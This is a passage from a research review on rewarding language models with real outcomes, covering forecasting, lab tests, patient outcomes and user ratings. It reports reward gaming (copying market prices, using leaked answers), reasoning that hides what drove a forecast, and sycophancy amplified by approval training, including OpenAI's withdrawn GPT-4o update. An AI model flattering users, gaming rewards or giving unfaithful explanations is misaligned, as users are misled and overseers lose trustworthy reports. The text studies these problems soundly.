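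The models trained on the log and Brier scores differ by only 0.0005 in Brier score. With the standard deviation assumed above, confirming a gap that small would take about 350,000 questions. When the researchers repeated these two training runs with different random seeds, the small differences in overall score were unstable, but a difference in the kinds of error persisted. According to a statistical model of the forecasts, the Brier-trained model made more use of relevant information, while the log-trained model's forecasts had less random variation. The log-trained model might therefore suit someone who acts on a single forecast, and the Brier-trained model someone who can average several.

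### Training on tomorrow's news

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wait for real outcomes before training a model on its forecasts. Each evening at 20:00, their system gives the model 500 questions that the next day's events should settle, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F. The model has to search the web at least once before stating a probability. At 20:30 the following evening, software collects the outcomes from the source websites, computes a Brier reward for each saved forecast and updates the model.

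After eight days of training, three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters had generally improved in accuracy, Brier score and calibration. Han and colleagues tested each day's version of the models on the same 500 questions on the same day, so easier questions can't explain the trend.

Over five days of observation, however, the researchers discarded 36% of the questions because the software could not find an outcome in time. Some sources were slow to report, and some events had been postponed or cancelled. The model therefore learns mostly from events that happen on schedule and that sources report promptly. Predicting events before they happen prevents the answers from leaking, but waiting only one day for outcomes excludes slower questions, such as whether a policy will last the year. An archive of past events can include those questions, but it may reveal the answers to the model.

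None of these experiments includes a matching model trained on experts' ratings of its forecasts, so they do not test Silver and Sutton's prediction that outcomes make a better reward than expert judgement. Han and colleagues note that UniPat AI runs a similar daily loop that scores the forecasting process against a rubric instead of scoring forecasts against outcomes, but they do not compare the two approaches.

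### When the answer leaks into the question

A model can look skilful at forecasting past events because information has leaked to it. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish feature leakage, where the input includes information that nobody had on the forecast date, from parametric leakage, where the model has already learned the outcome from its training text.

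A data set that contains only resolved questions can subtly leak answers. If it includes a question about whether something will happen by a distant date, the thing probably happened early. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues therefore kept only test questions originally due to close before they assembled the set. They also used OpenAI's o3 to find and remove questions whose news stories contained later information.

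*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) shows how large the effect of a leak can be. Fezzi asked four released models whether each of 675 late-stage cancer trials would run to completion. The trial registry lists planned enrolment at first, then replaces it with actual enrolment once the trial ends. The listed number looks like part of the design, but it can hint at the outcome because a trial that stops early has usually enrolled fewer patients. The ratio of actual to planned enrolment ranked a completed trial above a stopped one 75.5% of the time, while planned enrolment did no better than chance.

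The models had also memorised many of the trials. Even with the title, registry number and enrolment removed, they gave the exact eight-digit registry number for 43–69% of the trials. Fezzi then tested the models on 136 trials that the registry did not list as finished until after GPT-5.5's training cutoff. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked 72% of pairs correctly, down from 90% on the earlier trials, and GPT-5.5 ranked 65% correctly, down from 84%. The other two models were no longer clearly better than chance.

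Memory may not explain the whole drop, because the later trials could also have been harder to predict. Claude's training text ended later than GPT-5.5's, so for some of the 136 trials, only Claude's training text could have included the result. Claude's lead over GPT-5.5 was smallest on those trials, whereas memory would have made it larger. However, the comparison included only nine stopped trials whose results were too recent to be in either model's training text.

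Fezzi tested finished models and did not train any. If a developer trained a model on the same records, the reward would reinforce reading the enrolment figure and recalling the result. On a test set with the same flaw, this would look like forecasting skill.

### Copying the market price

An agent that searches the web can find the current price on a prediction market and give it as its forecast. Polymarket's prices beat the best model from Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, so an agent could have earned a higher reward by copying the price than by forecasting as well as that model. Han and colleagues did not block prediction markets in FutureWorld, and they leave open how much the agents relied on them. Copying can make a model's statements more accurate, because the market price is often a good estimate. But the model then repeats the market's mistakes, and its forecast adds nothing for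 a user who can look up the price.

A model can forecast worse than the market overall and still use information that isn't reflected in market prices. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues gave their models headlines but no market prices, then simulated a one-share bet against the market on every test question, adding a cent to each price for costs. The best system made a $52 profit on bets costing $433. Nearly all the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%, where its bets won about 12 percentage points more often than the prices implied.

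ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting systems, takes half its questions from forecasting sites and includes the site's current estimate in the prompt. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated what a forecaster would score by submitting that estimate unchanged. On the benchmark's index, always answering 50% earns 50 points and perfect foresight earns 100. The benchmark's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the estimate and 68.1 with it, below the 70.9 they would have scored by copying it.

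### Have models caught up with the best human forecasters?

Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, July 2026) argued that AI systems had reached their level, based partly on company founders' accounts of large trading profits. These accounts are weak evidence, since people whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it.

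The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published two weeks later, has better data. The institute, which runs the benchmark, found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between several systems and superforecasters. The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, and 0.14 to 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the half of the questions taken from forecasting sites. The institute considers these a better test of judgement than the other half, which software generates from data such as share prices.

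A high p-value means that the data don't rule out equal accuracy, but it doesn't show that accuracy is equal. The institute adds that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable with time. It also says the results fit equal accuracy better than an AI lead.

Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, rejects the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and made few updates, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts. It also objects that some of the questions that supposedly require judgement, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered largely from data. Finally, it notes that the institute had earlier found a correlation of 0.994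 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market prices in its prompts, so the leading systems may do no more than adjust a price.

Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions. Superforecasters beat the market, while the AI system matched it and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market trackers. This is useful evidence about one kind of decision, but there are few such decisions.

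Dominus's analysis weakens the claims of both sides. Of 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after correction for the number of tests. That comparison uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, which is ten days newer than the price in the prompt. Against the older price, 75% of leaderboard entries still did no better than copying it. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to a demonstrable lead, with average Brier scores 0.022 and 0.017 better than the market's. The superforecasters' figure comes from just 57 resolved questions and has an error range of 0.002 to 0.035, so the 0.005 gap between the two is far too small to show which is better.

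Scores on the published index can't be compared across months. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported 80.3 points for the superforecasters on these questions and 75.8 for the nearest AI system. By August, the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed, because the benchmark had rescaled the index as harder questions entered the pool.

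Metaculus uses more recent human forecasts, which avoids the objection about an old human baseline. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported on 1 December that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The result supersedes Good Judgment's remark in July that Metaculus's professionals were winning by a large margin. The best human and bot teams now seem to be near parity.

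The institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. Good Judgment expects the new round to repeat the flaws of the first unless the forecasters can confer and update their forecasts.

Cassi's system combines forecasts from several models with a search procedure that breaks each question into smaller ones. Much of its strength may come from that procedure, so parity would not show that outcome training works. The evidence for outcome training remains the comparisons of the same model before and after training.

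### Explanations that don't match the forecast

This training scores only the probability, so a model's explanation may not describe how it reached that number. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested this by removing news articles one at a time from the prompts of Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained for forecasting with verifiable rewards. Removing an article changed the forecast by more than five percentage points in 460 cases. In 107 of these (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs of the same prompt, so a user could not have told from it that the article mattered.

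When the researchers inserted a fabricated article instead, the model acknowledged the article's influence more often but trusted it too readily. It adopted and cited the false evidence on 81% of questions, and adopted it without mentioning it on only 2.5%. This isn't surprising if a model trains on genuine news, where it gains little from doubting a source.

The forecasts of a larger model from the same family were mostly determined before it began to reason. When Sarfati and colleagues forced it to answer immediately, it gave its usual answer on 67% of questions and stated nearly the same confidence. Reasoning before answering raised its accuracy by 1.9 percentage points.

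The researchers also trained a probe to estimate from the smaller model's internal activations whether each answer would prove correct. The probe's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. But the probe was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so its lower error doesn't show that the activations held better information about which answers were correct. The probe had learned from the outcomes how reliable the model was, and a simple correction of the stated confidence might have worked as well. In a separate test on mathematics, a corrected version of one model's stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than the probe.

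The evidence is stronger for GLM-4.5-Air, which the researchers used without forecasting training. The probe separated this model's right answers from its wrong ones better than its stated confidence did, even after the researchers removed cases where the reasoning had revealed the answer. The model's activations contained information about its accuracy that its stated confidence did not reflect.

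### Does the calibration carry over to the present and the past?

Most of the evidence on transfer concerns whether training on one kind of forecast improves another. The model in *Future-as-Label* trained on generated questions and also improved on human-written ones, though its calibration error was higher on the human-written questions (0.104) than on the generated ones (0.060). Han and colleagues' agents trained on yes-or-no questions and improved on multiple-choice and numerical ones. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), which fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on questions drawn from news, reports broader transfer, with calibration gains that generalise beyond the kind of data the model trained on.

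Sarfati and colleagues found less consistent transfer. On questions from Al Jazeera's reporting, which differed from the training questions in theme and format, Eternis-Forecaster's calibration error rose to 0.178, and its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only a little better than chance. On sports questions, its calibration was about as good as on the original test. Since calibration can fail to carry over from one news source to another, it could easily fail to carry over between questions about the future and questions about the past.

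Training on forecasts may not improve a model's judgement of its own memory. A model making a forecast is unsure because the outcome hasn't been decided, and it usually has relevant articles to read, whereas a model stating a fact about the past is unsure because it may have misremembered. Learning to judge news reports needn't help it tell when it has.

Part of what these models learn may be specific to forecasting questions. In Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues' comparison, 27% of the training events happened, and the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the starting model. Low probabilities are sensible for dramatic events in the news, but if the models did the same with factual claims, they would give too low a probability to true ones, such as the claim that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw.

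To measure how much the trained model's advantage depends on evidence, Ye and colleagues gave it and the original GLM-4.5-Air the same articles. The trained model's Brier score was better by about 0.06. Without any articles, it was still better by 0.035, so more than half of the advantage didn't depend on them. Some of that may come from better use of background knowledge, but a good sense of how such questions usually turn out would produce the same result.

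The trained model also found slightly better articles. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6 forecast more accurately from its search results than from the original model's, by 0.011 and 0.012 respectively. This search skill is more likely to carry over to claims about the present, since checking a recent fact also requires finding the right source.

A direct test would ask the same model, before and after outcome training, for probabilities on statements about past events. The share of true statements would need to vary, so that a model that habitually answers "unlikely" couldn't appear calibrated. The test would also need to check ordinary answers, because outcome training rewards a probability that the prompt asks for. A model that gives a claim a probability of 0.6 when asked may still state it as fact in an ordinary answer.

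## Laboratory results and patient outcomes

Nobody finds out whether a newly designed protein works until a laboratory makes it, or whether a treatment helps until a patient takes it. An election forecast, by contrast, can be checked against the result whether or not anyone acts on it. Laboratory and patient tests cost money and can take weeks or months, so they produce far fewer results than a software test suite does. They also tend to test a narrower claim than the one the model made.

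### What a binding test settles

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported an experiment in which GPT-6.2 was given the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to bind to them. One target was IL-7Rα, part of a receptor on immune cells. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本*, 2026), the model first proposed how a designed protein might interact with its target, then wrote and ran code to find shapes and amino acids that would support the interaction. Specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. The company Onava tested 322 designs in the laboratory and detected binding in 35 of them (10.9%).

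The Japanese site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) breaks down the successful designs by target: 18 for IL-17A, eight for VEGF-A, five for PD-L1, three for IL-7Rα and one for TrkA. Later tests would be needed to show whether they are specific, stable, active or safe.

A positive result shows that the protein binds its target under the test conditions, but it doesn't confirm the model's explanation of why. A design for IL-7Rα could attach at a different site from the one the model proposed, or at the proposed site because of a contact the explanation omits. Researchers could check the explanation by determining the structure of the two proteins bound together, or by changing the amino acids that supposedly hold them in place and seeing whether binding disappears. A failed design is ambiguous too, since the proposed interaction may have been wrong or the sequence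 may not have folded into the intended shape.

The specialised models also contributed to the hit rate, so it can't be credited to GPT-6.2 alone. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported a 19% hit rate, but from a different experiment. On a computer benchmark, a stronger internal OpenAI model scored 43.7%, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. OpenAI's *accelerating life sciences research with retro biosciences* had already acknowledged that such scores may not carry over to a laboratory.

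### Using measurements as a reward

Laboratory measurements serve as feedback only if they change what the model does next. *Aligning protein-generative models to experimental fitness with ProteinDPO* does this with direct preference optimisation, which normally trains a chatbot on pairs of answers ranked by people and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. Here the prompt is a protein's structure, the answers are amino-acid sequences, and laboratory measurements of stability determine the ranking. The review *Steering generative models for protein design* describes a similar use of reinforcement learning to obtain brighter versions of CreiLOV, a fluorescent protein.

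In both cases a physical measurement replaces human preference. But these models write sequences rather than claims, so their training can't show whether experimental feedback makes a model more truthful.

*Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025) comes closer, because its model, ether0, reasons about molecules in words. The researchers trained it with verifiable rewards on tasks such as designing and modifying molecules. They don't expect it to do well on inorganic chemistry, since it learned mostly from organic molecules. *LabEvolver* (2026) doesn't change the model's weights, but stores feedback from a robotic laboratory for the model to use later. Its physical tasks include pouring set quantities of liquid and adjusting acidity.

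### Simulated laboratories and predicted results

Even experiments on software can take a lot of computing time. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) draws on records of 2,653 experiments on language models, which took a total of 171,862 hours on H100 graphics processors, or about 65 hours per experiment. At that rate, testing one group of 64 proposals, the group size in the original work on GRPO, would take more than 4,000 processor hours.

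*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) avoids most of this cost by rewarding proposals for their predicted results. A second model reads records of earlier experiments and estimates how much each new proposal would help. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, such records made predictions more accurate, raising their average rank correlation with real results from 0.506 to 0.774 across five research settings. For one model, maximum reasoning effort raised the correlation only from 0.609 to 0.648, while adding the records at low effort raised it to 0.892.

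Still, the reward is a prediction, so a consistent error in it will persist until someone runs the experiment and adds the result to the records.

A simulation is another cheap substitute, because its designers know the right answer. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) gives a model a claimed treatment effect, a table of data, a log of quality problems and a budget for new experiments. A program then checks the model's decision. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model on laboratory tasks and tested it on new ones. Between the eighth and sixteenth training updates, its success rate on 30 replication tasks rose from 58% to 72%. On eight tasks about comparing methods, it went from 17% to 12.5%, a difference of only three successes in 64 attempts. When the training included method comparisons, the final rates were 58% on replication and 33% on comparing methods. Each figure comes from a single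 training run, but there is no sign that practice on laboratory data improved the model's judgement of methods.

### How much of an AI-written report holds up?

A research report contains many claims besides the final result, and auditors can check each one. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that analyses data and reads papers for up to 12 hours before it writes a report. The researchers asked scientists to test 102 statements from three reports without seeing the code or papers behind them. The scientists found 79.4% of the statements accurate.

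Accuracy was 85.5% for statements about data analysis, 82.1% for claims about the literature and 57.9% for interpretations that combined the two. The last figure corresponds to 11 of 19 statements, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The evaluators could also confirm a statement by repeating the analysis on the same data, which would not have revealed whether the result was a chance pattern in that data.

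One of the Kosmos studies shows why interpretations are harder to get right. The system analysed chemicals in the brains of cooled mice, and its estimates of how the main ones had changed almost exactly matched those of human researchers. It then concluded that the cells were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, instead of making new ones. But the measurements recorded how much of each chemical was present, not how fast the cells were making it, so they couldn't show whether the explanation was right.

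*ScientistCrew* (2026) found a similar weakness in five AI-written papers that people audited by hand. The numbers were almost always right, but some claims covered more methods or settings than the study had tested. In a demonstration, an automatic auditor approved a sentence about linear classifiers in general based on a result about logistic regression, which is only one type of linear classifier.

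Other agents do much worse with numbers. *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which agents write follow-up papers to recent research, uses a language model to judge whether each paper faithfully reports the work behind it. Only 21 of 135 papers passed. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers to find out why. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run.

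A reward based on this audit would need to do more than search the files for the reported number, because that search would accept 87–95% of these misattributed figures. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter program that also compares the surrounding text with the possible sources. Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 claims it certified. But it certified only 23% of the claims it examined, and most of the rest were traceable too, so a reward based on it would penalise many accurate statements. The benchmark's pass rate also depends on the judge. On a sample of 30 papers, a second language model passed twice as many as the first judge.

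### Three checks on medical advice

Researchers can evaluate medical advice by comparing it with a reference answer, asking physicians to judge it, or following what happens to patients. Jha and colleagues used reference answers when they trained models on questions from medical entrance exams. This method is fast, but it leaves out the person who has to describe the symptoms and act on the reply.

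A randomised trial led by the University of Oxford tested how well people made decisions with AI in ten medical scenarios that doctors had helped to write. According to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026), people who consulted AI made no better decisions than people who used other methods, such as an internet search. The trial is still closest to a reference-answer check, because the scenarios involved no real patients.

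Two studies at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, used the other two checks on real visits. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship, provide most of the care. Penda's AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review their notes during a visit and shows a green tick, a yellow advisory or a red alert that they must acknowledge. The officer makes the final decision.

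*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared officers randomly assigned to work with or without the tool, across 39,849 visits. Physicians rated a sample of 5,666 records without knowing which group each visit belonged to. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki et al.) then reported a randomised trial run at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Experts judged its main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days.

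| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' judgement of the records | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 1.74 times as high with AI, and of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times |
| Patient outcomes | 3.8% not feeling better with AI, 4.3% without (p = 0.23) | 2.2% treatment failure with AI, 2.0% without (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, p = 0.13) |
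| Patients lost to follow-up | About 61% | About 1% |

Both studies found better records but no significant difference in patient outcomes. Part of the explanation may be that the experts rated notes, and a fuller note can earn a better rating without any change in care. By the end of the first study, officers with the tool wrote about 600 characters per visit, compared with about 490 for those without it. In the trial, Agweyu and colleagues detected no difference in correct antibiotic use or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or childhood malnutrition.

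Physicians also disagreed about what counts as an error. When two of them rated the same visit in the first study, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only 0.22 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4.1's ratings of the same kind of records showed a 21.5% drop in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest this gap may have arisen because a language model was already checking the officers' notes as they wrote them. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it.

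Most of these figures describe the officers' work. The best evidence on the model's own advice is the trial's expert review of 1,000 responses that had triggered red alerts. The experts rated 92% of the responses definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%, so good advice often had little chance to help.

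The trial may also have been too small. Its estimates ranged from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more, with five fewer as the average. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, a trial would need

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.02\times 0.98+0.015\times 0.985)}{0.005^2}\approx 10{,}800$$

patients in each group. This trial had about 4,700 in each, and the real requirement is higher because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results.

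### Why patient outcomes make a weak reward

If a developer gave a model a reward of 1 whenever the patient recovered, nearly all advice, good or bad, would probably earn it, since about 96% of the patients who answered the follow-up call in the first Penda study felt better. The reward would also be hard to use with GRPO, which compares a group of answers to the same prompt. Unlike an election result, which can score every forecast in the group, a patient's outcome can score only the treatment the patient received.

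Comparing different patients introduces confounding, in which something other than the advice affects the result. In the trial, the raw failure rates slightly favoured the officers without AI, with an odds ratio of 1.08, but after adjustment for clinic and officer the ratio was 0.77, which favoured AI. The groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, the analysis included 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other. Neither result is statistically significant, but a reward based on raw outcomes could have pushed the model in the wrong direction. Without random assignment the problem would be worse, since officers might consult the model mainly about their sickest patients.

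Missing follow-up can bias the reward as well. If patients who go to another clinic or become seriously ill are less likely to answer the phone, the model learns mostly from those who did well. Where patients next seek care can also be misleading. Korom and colleagues found that patients whom physicians judged to have received inappropriate drugs sought care outside Penda less often (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). The researchers think patients were reacting to whether they got the medication they felt they needed. If staying with the clinic counted as success, the reward would favour unnecessary prescriptions.

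The worst outcomes are too rare to give a model much feedback. Only 31 of the 9,347 patients in the trial's main analysis died or went to hospital, and Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in such events could take more than 100,000 patients. A model could repeat a dangerous error many times before a resulting death affected its rewards.

There is also no record of what would have happened with different care. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer named Njeri credits AI Consult with helping to catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. Njeri believes the child would otherwise have gone home undiagnosed, which is plausible but couldn't be observed. The first Penda study recorded part of the alternative, because the tool also ran silently for officers without access. One of their patients, a young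 adult with chest pain, died after the tool produced several red alerts that the officer couldn't see. The log shows the advice, but not whether following it would have saved the patient.

### What a trial would have to measure

Neither Penda study used its results to retrain the model. A trial of outcome feedback would need at least two copies of one model, trained on the same visits, with one rewarded for patient outcomes and the other for physicians' ratings. A third copy, without this extra training, would show whether either kind of training helped. Researchers would test the copies in clinics that had supplied no training data and randomly assign officers to use one of them.

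Researchers would also have to record specific claims from each copy before the results came in, such as an 80% chance of bacterial pneumonia or a 5% chance that treatment will fail. Recovery is a poor test of the pneumonia claim, since a patient can recover after a wrong diagnosis. Researchers would need to order a confirming test for a random sample of patients, whatever the model had advised. If they tested only the patients it flagged, they wouldn't find the diagnoses it missed. The people interpreting the tests shouldn't know which copy made the claim.

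Such a trial could detect a difference in the accuracy of claims well before it could detect a benefit to patients. If the scores vary about as much as in the earlier forecasting example, roughly 1,770 checked claims would give an 80% chance of detecting a Brier score difference of 0.01 between two copies. Detecting a reduction of five treatment failures per 1,000 patients would take more than 21,000 patients.

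## Approval from users and raters

A chatbot user can click a thumbs-up seconds after reading an answer, whereas a clinical trial may need thousands of patients to detect a small benefit. Users and paid raters also give feedback on almost every subject that models write about, including many that no proof assistant, document or experiment covers. But a rating records whether somebody liked the answer. If people tend to like answers that agree with them, training on ratings can produce *sycophancy*, which is agreement with a user's stated or implied belief when that belief is false.

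### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward is a second network's prediction of what people prefer. Training raises the average reward while penalising drift from the starting model. If it reaches the best possible trade-off, the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ becomes

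$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $r$ is the learned reward, $\beta$ is the strength of the optimisation, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Let $g$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The theorem gives the change in the rate of agreement:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\,e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}.$$

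Since $Z$ is positive, sycophancy rises exactly when agreement is positively correlated, among the starting model's answers, with the exponential of the reward.

Suppose a model agrees with a certain false belief 30% of the time, agreeing earns 1.0, correcting the user earns 0.5, and $\beta=2$. Each agreeing answer gets a weight of $e^2\approx 7.39$ and each correction a weight of $e^1\approx 2.72$, so the new rate of agreement is

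$$\frac{0.3\times 7.39}{0.3\times 7.39+0.7\times 2.72}\approx 0.54.$$

Raters don't have to be very biased to produce this. In the Bradley-Terry model, the usual way to turn comparisons into rewards, a reward gap of 0.5 means people choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. If they chose it 55% of the time, the gap would be only 0.2, but agreement would still rise to 39%, or to 76% with $\beta=10$.

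A model that rarely agrees with the falsehood initially has some protection. If agreement starts at 1%, the original gap raises it to just 2.7%. Shapira and colleagues point out that a confident starting model almost eliminates the effect, but this depends on how hard the developer optimises. With $\beta=10$, agreement rises from 1% to 60%.

The average reward doesn't always predict whether agreement will rise or fall, because the exponential gives extra weight to the highest scores. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0.3 and the tenth, which is especially charming, scores 1.5. Agreeing answers then have a lower average score (0.42) than corrections. Weak optimisation ($\beta=0.5$) lowers agreement slightly, from 30% to 29.6%, but stronger optimisation ($\beta=2$) raises it to 36.5%, because the few charming answers get much more weight.

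Raters may favour agreement because they find it kinder or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, since an independent rater is less likely to hold the same false belief. They didn't test this, but it matters for chatbots, where the person clicking the thumbs-up is nearly always the person who asked.

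### How often rewards favour the false belief

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap in real reward models by adding a user's wrong guess, or an objection to the model's answer, to factual questions. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The reward therefore favoured correction on most prompts, but training a model to maximise it would still push the model towards the user's mistake on a large minority.

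They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the chosen answer more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where agreement had earned a higher reward, and less likely on the others. They had measured those reward gaps on a different model's answers, so the pattern wasn't specific to one model's wording.

Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief:

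$$\lambda=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right),$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ over agreeing and correcting answers. In the 30% example, $\lambda=\tfrac12\ln(7.39/2.72)=0.5$, which cancels the gap and leaves agreement at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all models no more sycophantic than the starting one, this penalty gives the one closest to the result of ordinary training. It prevents an increase but doesn't remove the sycophancy that was already there.

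Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a model with the penalty, which applies only when the model agrees with a user's false belief. To use it, developers have to know which beliefs are false, and better engineering might not solve that problem. In mathematics they can check beliefs against an answer key, but then they could also use the key to set the reward. In fields where developers rely on ratings because they have no other way to check answers, they lack the information the penalty requires. The penalty also needs a detector for agreement, and Shapira and colleagues warn that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its errors.

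### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

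User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version, but a trial that measures approval is unlikely to reveal faults that users like. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong decision.

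This is the best-known case of training on user approval going wrong in a widely used product, and it fits the theory well. It is limited evidence about the cause, because several things changed at once and OpenAI's account doesn't compare the update with a version trained without the thumbs ratings. The ratings probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

### Training a model to sound warm

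Users and raters may also reward a friendly manner, which could lead to more errors. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*. They rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content, then fine-tuned five models on the result. The models ranged from one with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o.

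In models trained to be warm, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase, after adjusting for differences between models and tests, was 7.4 points. The range given in the study's abstract, 10 to 30 points, is well above these averages. The increase was 11 points when the user also stated a wrong belief, 11.9 when the user expressed sadness and 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study, uses the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models answer that it is a hoax, but a warm one might describe coughing as an interesting response.

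Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Their answers were shorter, but their error rate was still 7 points higher after adjusting for length. The researchers also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The resulting error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than the originals', so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the warm models' extra errors. In a 2025 preprint of the study, they also instructed two models to be warm, without any training. The effect was similar but weaker and less consistent.

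These experiments show that a warm style, which people might reward, can make answers less accurate even when nobody intends to reward agreement. However, no user or rater supplied a reward in them. To link the loss of accuracy to approval, researchers would need to show that ratings favour the warm versions when those versions get facts wrong.

### Which training stage makes models give way

The amplification theorem describes a change from a starting model but doesn't address how sycophantic that model already is. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families, mostly with 7 to 8 billion parameters. These included base models, which have only learned to predict text, and versions saved after later stages of training. The questions were multiple choice, so the researchers could read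 the probability of each option directly.

Researchers separated how far a user's claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and a wrong one 0.3, while the same model after further training gives them 0.9 and 0.05. In log-odds, the right answer leads by 0.51 in the base model and by 2.89 in the trained model. If a user's suggestion shifts both models by 1 toward the wrong answer, only the base model switches, even though the suggestion influenced both equally. Counting changed answers would therefore make the trained model look less sycophantic.

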